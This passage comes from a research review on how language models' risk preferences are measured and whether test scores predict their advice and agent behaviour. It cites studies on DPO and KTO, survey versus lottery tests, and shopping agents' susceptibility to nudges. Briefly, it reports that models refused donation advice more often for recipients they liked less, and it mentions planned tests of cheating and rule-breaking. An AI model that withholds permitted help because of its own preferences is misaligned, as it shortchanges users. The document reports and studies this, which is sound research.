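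They then trained the models with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce one text in a pair and less likely to produce the other. For a persona labelled "risk-seeking", the favoured text might describe gambling as thrilling and the other might praise low-risk options. The parameters mostly moved in the intended direction, but not far enough. For new personas described as cautious about both gains and losses, Llama's exponent for gains fell from 1.220 to 1.212 and its λ rose from 0.32 to 0.55.

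An exponent above 1 and a λ below 1 still describe someone who likes risk. If a 50% chance is weighted as 50%, this supposedly cautious character values a 50% chance of $100 at $56 and turns down the sure $45. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the fitting formula, as printed, compares a dollar amount with a utility that has not been converted back into dollars. But the experiment provides no evidence that a model trained on statements about risk will make choices that match those statements.

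The training labels are a separate problem because they came from the models' own classifications. Liu and colleagues take the gap between men and women as a sign of accuracy, since research finds women more risk-averse on average. But an average difference does not justify calling nearly every woman risk-averse. A woman who likes risk would get advice suited to a stereotype rather than to her own attitude.

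### A training method named after prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, sounds as if it should make a model gamble like a person. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it to train models on outputs that people have marked simply as desirable or undesirable. Its "reward" for an output *y* to a prompt *x* measures how much more likely the output has become since training began:

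$$r = \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the model's current probability of producing the output and π_ref is its original probability. If training doubles the probability, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. KTO then assigns the output a value relative to a reference point *z*, which is the average reward across the model's outputs:

$$v = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\lambda_D}{1 + e^{-\beta(r - z)}} & \text{if the output is desirable} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\lambda_U}{1 + e^{-\beta(z - r)}} & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

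Training raises this value by making desirable outputs more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The parameter β controls how quickly the value levels off. The formula borrows the reference point and the flattening curve from prospect theory, but little else. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function because it made training numerically unstable. They left out probability weighting because a person who judges an output does not see the model's whole range of possible outputs. They also replaced the single loss-aversion factor with two weights that the developer sets.

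KTO's formula describes the person who judges the outputs, and its gains and losses are changes in the probability of a piece of text, not amounts of money. If the judges approved of answers that took the even chance of $100 over the sure $45, KTO would make those answers more likely, pushing the model towards choosing by expected value. The content of the feedback shapes the model's attitude to risk, while the curve determines how strongly each example counts.

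Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that two widely used training methods, including the one Liu and colleagues used, belong to the same mathematical family and imply similar value curves. Marks and Vollberg measured values of λ near 1 in most chat models, which would be surprising if the shape of the curve were enough to make a model loss-averse.

### The case for each standard

Matching people is the right goal when a model stands in for them, as in Horton and colleagues' pilot experiments. A simulated investor who never panics can't help predict a panic, whether or not the panic is rational. But the average alone is a poor target because it doesn't distinguish a population in which half the people would take the $45 and half would not from one in which everybody is indifferent. A researcher planning a policy needs to know which it is.

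The case for expected value is strongest when a model makes many small, independent choices for an owner who cares about the total. Over 1,000 choices, always taking the sure amount yields $45,000. Always gambling yields $50,000 on average, with less than a one in 1,000 chance of yielding under $45,000. Over ten choices, gambling has a 38% chance of yielding less than always taking the sure amount. The argument fails if the gambles can all fail for the same reason, as a thousand loans to one industry can, or if a single loss would ruin the owner.

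Consistency with expected utility is the least demanding standard. A developer can apply it without deciding how cautious or patient anyone ought to be, and it reveals faults such as cyclical preferences, which can cost the owner money whatever the owner wants. Defenders of ambiguity aversion would dispute even this standard, since they reject one of Savage's postulates. The standard also does not show whether an agent is too timid for its job, because a perfectly consistent model can still refuse nearly every worthwhile risk.

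When a model advises someone or spends their money, the user's own attitude has the strongest claim to be the standard, because the user bears the result. But users also misread odds and overlook consequences, and a faithful adviser might reproduce those errors. Bernheim and colleagues distinguish misunderstanding what an option leads to from having an objective that others find odd. They doubt that any evidence could prove an objective wrong if the person understood the options and chose the best one by their own criteria. Wakker similarly points to methods that use prospect theory to remove biases from people's choices and estimate their underlying tastes. An adviser following this approach would tell the user that the gamble pays $50 on average and check that they understand the odds. If the user still preferred the $45, the adviser would recommend it.

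## Whether test scores predict how models act and advise

A developer may want an adviser that follows each user's attitude to risk, or an agent that maximises expected value. In both cases the developer cares about what the model does in use, but most tests score its choices between two lettered options. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts behaviour outside the test.

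A precise, stable score can have no predictive validity at all. If *R* is the reliability of a measurement, meaning the correlation between two repetitions of it, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{test}}\,R_{\text{behaviour}}}$$

With reliabilities of 0.81 for the test and 0.64 for the behaviour, even a perfect underlying link would appear as a correlation of only 0.72. But if there is no underlying link, even a perfectly reliable test won't predict the behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent barely changed across dozens of rewordings, so it is reliable, but it may not predict how the model acts or advises.

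Test results that predict a model's further answers to the same kind of question may not predict how it acts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices between outcomes predicted 94% of further choices on average, but the study reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

### What predicts risk-taking in people

Renato Frey and colleagues compared many measures of risk-taking in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017). Lotteries and similar tasks correlated weakly with one another and with people's reported behaviour. Survey questions did better on both counts. Economists prefer lotteries to questionnaires because lotteries can pay real money, whereas people can describe themselves as risk-takers in a questionnaire whether or not they are.

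Other laboratory games have a mixed record of predicting what people do outside the laboratory. Dean Karlan found in 2005 that behaviour in a trust game predicted who would repay a loan. Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez found in 2019 that games about sharing and trust did not predict small good deeds.

### Fifty-four models and 547 people

Sara Fish, Felix Sosa and Sonia Murthy put the same question to language models in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They started with 54 models that six developers had released between January 2025 and July 2026, and gave each one eight tests:

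| Type | Tests |
|---|---|
| Surveys | 30 questions on how likely one would be to do things such as take a skydiving class; 53 questions from a global survey |
| Lotteries | Three price lists with a prize of $10; five with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion |
| Writing advice | Replies to 26 dilemmas from real chat logs; replies to 508 dilemmas written for the study |
| Rating advice | Choices between a riskier and a safer reply to each dilemma, for both sets |

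In a typical dilemma, someone was considering paying to retrain for a new career, which might waste the money or might leave them better off. For the writing tests, another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged which of two replies was riskier, and the researchers turned these comparisons into a score for each model. For the rating tests, Grok 4.20 wrote the riskier reply and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the safer one.

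Fish and colleagues then screened out models whose scores would be hard to interpret. To pass, a model had to correctly answer at least 95% of a set of questions on the economics of risk, give similar answers when asked again, and switch fairly cleanly from the lottery to the sure amount as that amount rose. Of the 54 models, 29 passed, so the results apply to fairly capable and consistent models.

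The team also ran two preregistered experiments with people and kept 547 of 840 recruits after checks on attention, comprehension and use of AI. Everyone answered the 30-question survey and made the $10 lottery choices, with a one in ten chance of being paid for one of those choices. In one experiment, 254 people each wrote two dilemmas from their own lives and rated the two models' replies. In the other, 293 people wrote replies to those dilemmas.

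The next table shows how well the survey and the $10 lotteries predicted a preference for the riskier replies, measured from −2 to 2. Each slope is the change in that preference per extra point on the test, with standard errors in brackets.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for the survey | 0.168 (0.085) | 0.527 (0.165) |
| Variation explained by the survey | 1.7% | 27.8% |
| Slope for the lotteries | −0.199 (0.368) | −4.166 (3.490) |
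| Variation explained by the lotteries | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| Variation explained by both together | 2.1% | 28.0% |

The survey predicted which advice people and models preferred, but the lotteries did not for either group. The survey also predicted how risky the models' own written advice was, but not how risky people's was.

Fish and colleagues conclude that surveys have "amplified" predictive power in models, but this depends on the units. Models' survey scores varied much less than people's, so the gap is smaller when measured in standard deviations. A model one standard deviation above the average preferred the riskier replies by an extra 0.16 points, compared with 0.12 for a person. The survey explains more of the variation among models partly because each model rated 508 pairs of replies three times, and averaging over so many ratings removes noise, while each person rated only two pairs.

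The effect on written advice is small. Each extra survey point raised the chance that a model recommended the riskier course by 5.1 percentage points, which amounts to a rise from about 43% for the most cautious model to 50% for the most adventurous.

The survey scores may also reflect differences between developers more than between individual models. Across the 29 models, the published scores correlate at 0.53 with the preference for riskier replies and at 0.39 with the riskiness of written advice on the 508 dilemmas. Without Anthropic's seven Claude models, both correlations fall to about 0.21, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of 22. In their self-descriptions, all seven Claude models were more adventurous than average, and each had a stronger preference for the riskier replies than any of the other 22 models.

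Fish and colleagues checked their result on five newer models, which roughly followed the original trend. But four of the five came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they might have followed the trend even if the survey measures only a difference between those two companies. The survey is therefore weak evidence for choosing between two models from the same developer.

### A model as judge

The scores for written advice depend on how well Gemini 3.8 Flash recognises risky advice. On 66% of pairs, it gave exactly the same verdict as the people who wrote the dilemmas, compared with 39% expected by chance. If a verdict of "about the same" counts as agreeing with any other verdict, agreement rises to 92%, compared with 88% expected by chance.

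The judge is therefore only a rough guide to any single reply. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent error, such as treating blunt language as risky, would remain. Two other models used as judges ranked the 29 models almost identically (correlations of at least 0.96), so the ranking isn't due to a quirk of one judge, though all three could share the same error.

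A better check replaced the general verdict with a choice between two concrete recommendations, such as "quit your job" and "keep your job". The new scores correlated at 0.89 with the original ones across the 508 dilemmas, so tone does not explain most of the result. The rating tests depend less on a judge because people rated the replies. They rated Grok's as the riskier ones about four times as often as GPT-5.6 Terra's. The rankings also hardly changed when other models rewrote both replies in their own style.

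The survey's predictions held up under new prompts and, mostly, under different amounts of reasoning. They were stronger when models reasoned more, and at the lowest reasoning setting the survey no longer detectably predicted written advice.

The team also checked whether models told people what they wanted to hear. The asker's survey score had no clear effect on the advice (3.2 percentage points per survey point, with a standard error of 2.4). This is discouraging for an adviser that ought to follow the user's own attitude, although a short dilemma may not reveal much about that attitude.

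### Why lotteries might fail

The simplest explanation is that models treat lotteries as arithmetic problems. On the $10 lotteries, 14 of the 29 models scored exactly as a chooser who maximises expected value would. Because those 14 models have the same score, it cannot predict differences in how they act or advise.

But arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because models' scores on the larger lotteries did differ and still did not predict their advice. Models valued those lotteries at 32% below expected value on average, with individual models ranging from 5% to 51% below. People's scores on the $10 lotteries also did not predict which advice they preferred, even though those scores varied about ten times as much as the models' did.

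Another problem is that lotteries with large prizes measure assumptions about wealth. Claude Opus 5 took a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, although the gamble is worth $100,000 on average. Someone with logarithmic utility would make the same choice even if they already had $1 million. Opus 5 also rated itself fairly likely to go whitewater rafting, which doesn't contradict its choice of the sure money. Fish and colleagues suggest that the survey measures openness to experience, while the large lotteries reflect caution about money. However, using only the survey's financial questions did not bring its results closer to those of the lotteries.

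Dilemmas also require a model to estimate payoffs and probabilities that a lottery would state. The person considering a new career doesn't say how likely it is to work out, and staying in the old job may not be safe either. Two models with the same attitude to risk could give opposite advice because one expects retraining to work and the other does not. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues describe a method that could separate a model's expectations from its preferences. They ask the model to estimate probabilities as well as make a decision, then work out which costs and benefits would best explain the decision given those estimates.

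Another way to find out would be to add odds and payoffs to the dilemmas in stages. If choices in the lotteries began to predict advice once the dilemmas included these numbers, their absence would have been the main obstacle.

### From stated preferences to conduct

A model's general statements can be poor predictors even of its answers about specific cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and then gave them specific scenarios on the same themes. They measured how much the probability of following a principle changed between the general question and the scenarios, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). The average change was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about risk, it was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini, and GPT-4.1 reversed completely on one of these questions.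 Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to take a side on 84% of the general questions, so the researchers could not score it.

Some of these shifts are reasonable. One general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while in its scenarios the model had to choose a partner as a particular character. A model could answer yes to the general question and still put money first in a scenario without being inconsistent. The scenarios are also questions, so the study compares two kinds of answer and observes no actions.

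Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, came closer to conduct. They asked five unnamed leading models which of 72 possible recipients of donations they preferred, over every pair. Then, in separate conversations, they tested whether the resulting ranking predicted what the models did for users:

| Behaviour | Link with the preference ranking |
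|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to choose | Correlation of 0.94–0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlation of 0.80–0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, correlation of 0.57–0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, the opposite in one, no clear link in two |
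| Completing research and hacking tasks to benefit a recipient | No detectable link in any model |

Models' preferences predicted their behaviour less well as the behaviour became less like the original question. Asking which recipient a user should choose is nearly the same as asking which one the model prefers, so the highest correlations mostly show that models answer consistently. On the reading questions, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. The longer tasks covered only ten recipients per model, and Slama and colleagues warn that these tasks could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may override preferences when a user needs a task done well.

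Researchers can also use games to compare models' answers with their actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their choices in the final round of several games, where no later rounds can affect the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

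### Agents exposed to nudges

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as a preselected option, that steers people without removing options or changing the incentives much. Nudge experiments measure an agent's behaviour directly, in a setting closer to its work.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight older models a game that people had already played. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to see what is in them. People took a certain basket 51% of the time when it was unmarked and 88% of the time when it was offered as the default. When offered the default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it essentially every time.

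This was reasonable, because the default was the basket with the most prizes. GPT-4o's average score rose from 163 to 180 points, slightly above the 175 that people scored with the same nudge. When the game instead suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time and the models 62–99%. GPT-4o had matched people's scores without suggestions, but it scored significantly below them with suggestions.

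In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, the same group (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. Each agent compared two products and put one in the basket. The researchers varied the order of the products and added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" The table shows the change in the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points, for five of the models and for 30 people who chose between the same products.

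| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0 | 24.2 | 18.7 | 38.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |

The user had expressed no preferences, and a buyer with nothing else to go on should favour the better-rated or cheaper product. Cherep and colleagues' description of the agents as "strongly biased choosers" is therefore too harsh for ratings and prices. The clearest fault was in GPT-4.1 Nano, which was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it saw that one first.

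The comparison with people also exaggerates how strong the agents' preferences are. Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which can turn a slight preference into an almost certain choice. Low temperature cannot fully explain the results, though, since GPT-5 ran at temperature 1 and still responded strongly.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 caution against relying on lotteries to predict other choices. Ge and colleagues had found both models close to risk-neutral when the odds were stated, yet a line of sales text moved their choices by 19–31 points even when the products' ratings and prices differed. The effect was larger when the products were equally good on paper, as one would expect if the text broke a tie.

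More reasoning does not reliably protect an agent from nudges. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) ran 3,600 agents, built on six recent models, through a simulated grocery shop. High reasoning made the agents less likely to follow a preselected default but more likely to follow information about what other shoppers had chosen. The first effect appeared mainly in the developers' larger models, and the second mainly in the smaller ones.

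Models that choose without generating text were even easier to steer with a default. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and Halimeh, 2026) adapted the shopping experiment to three of them, including Jev. All three took the preselected product in 97.5–99.9% of choices, compared with 47–49% without a nudge. Jev's choices had barely changed between the gain and loss wordings of the original disease problem, so its low framing score did not mean it would resist a default.

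A line about the user in the agent's instructions can remove some of these effects. When Cherep and colleagues told the shopping agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the nudges almost stopped working. But the agents overreacted to whatever the instructions mentioned, and largely ignored ratings when told only that the user had a tight budget. An agent's response to a nudge therefore depends on its instructions as well as on the model, so it is harder to predict by testing the model alone.

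### What the evidence does not cover

The nudge experiments did not measure each agent's attitudes beforehand, so they can't show which test would have predicted its behaviour. Fish and colleagues did link tests to later behaviour, but only to the advice models gave. A model that recommends a career change in a chat might still manage a portfolio cautiously. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, steering changed how small models described themselves without changing how they played. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that their lottery results may not carry over to agents, and they plan to test whether a model's risk profile predicts cheating on tasks or breaking safety rules.

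These studies also do not cover present bias or ambiguity aversion. For present bias, researchers could test a model for preference reversals, then give it a month-long project and record how often it postponed a tedious check it had scheduled. For ambiguity aversion, they could compare a model's bets on both colours in Ellsberg's urns with its choices between suppliers with long records and suppliers with none. The model may have good reasons to avoid an unknown supplier, so researchers would need to ask what failure rate it expected from each one.
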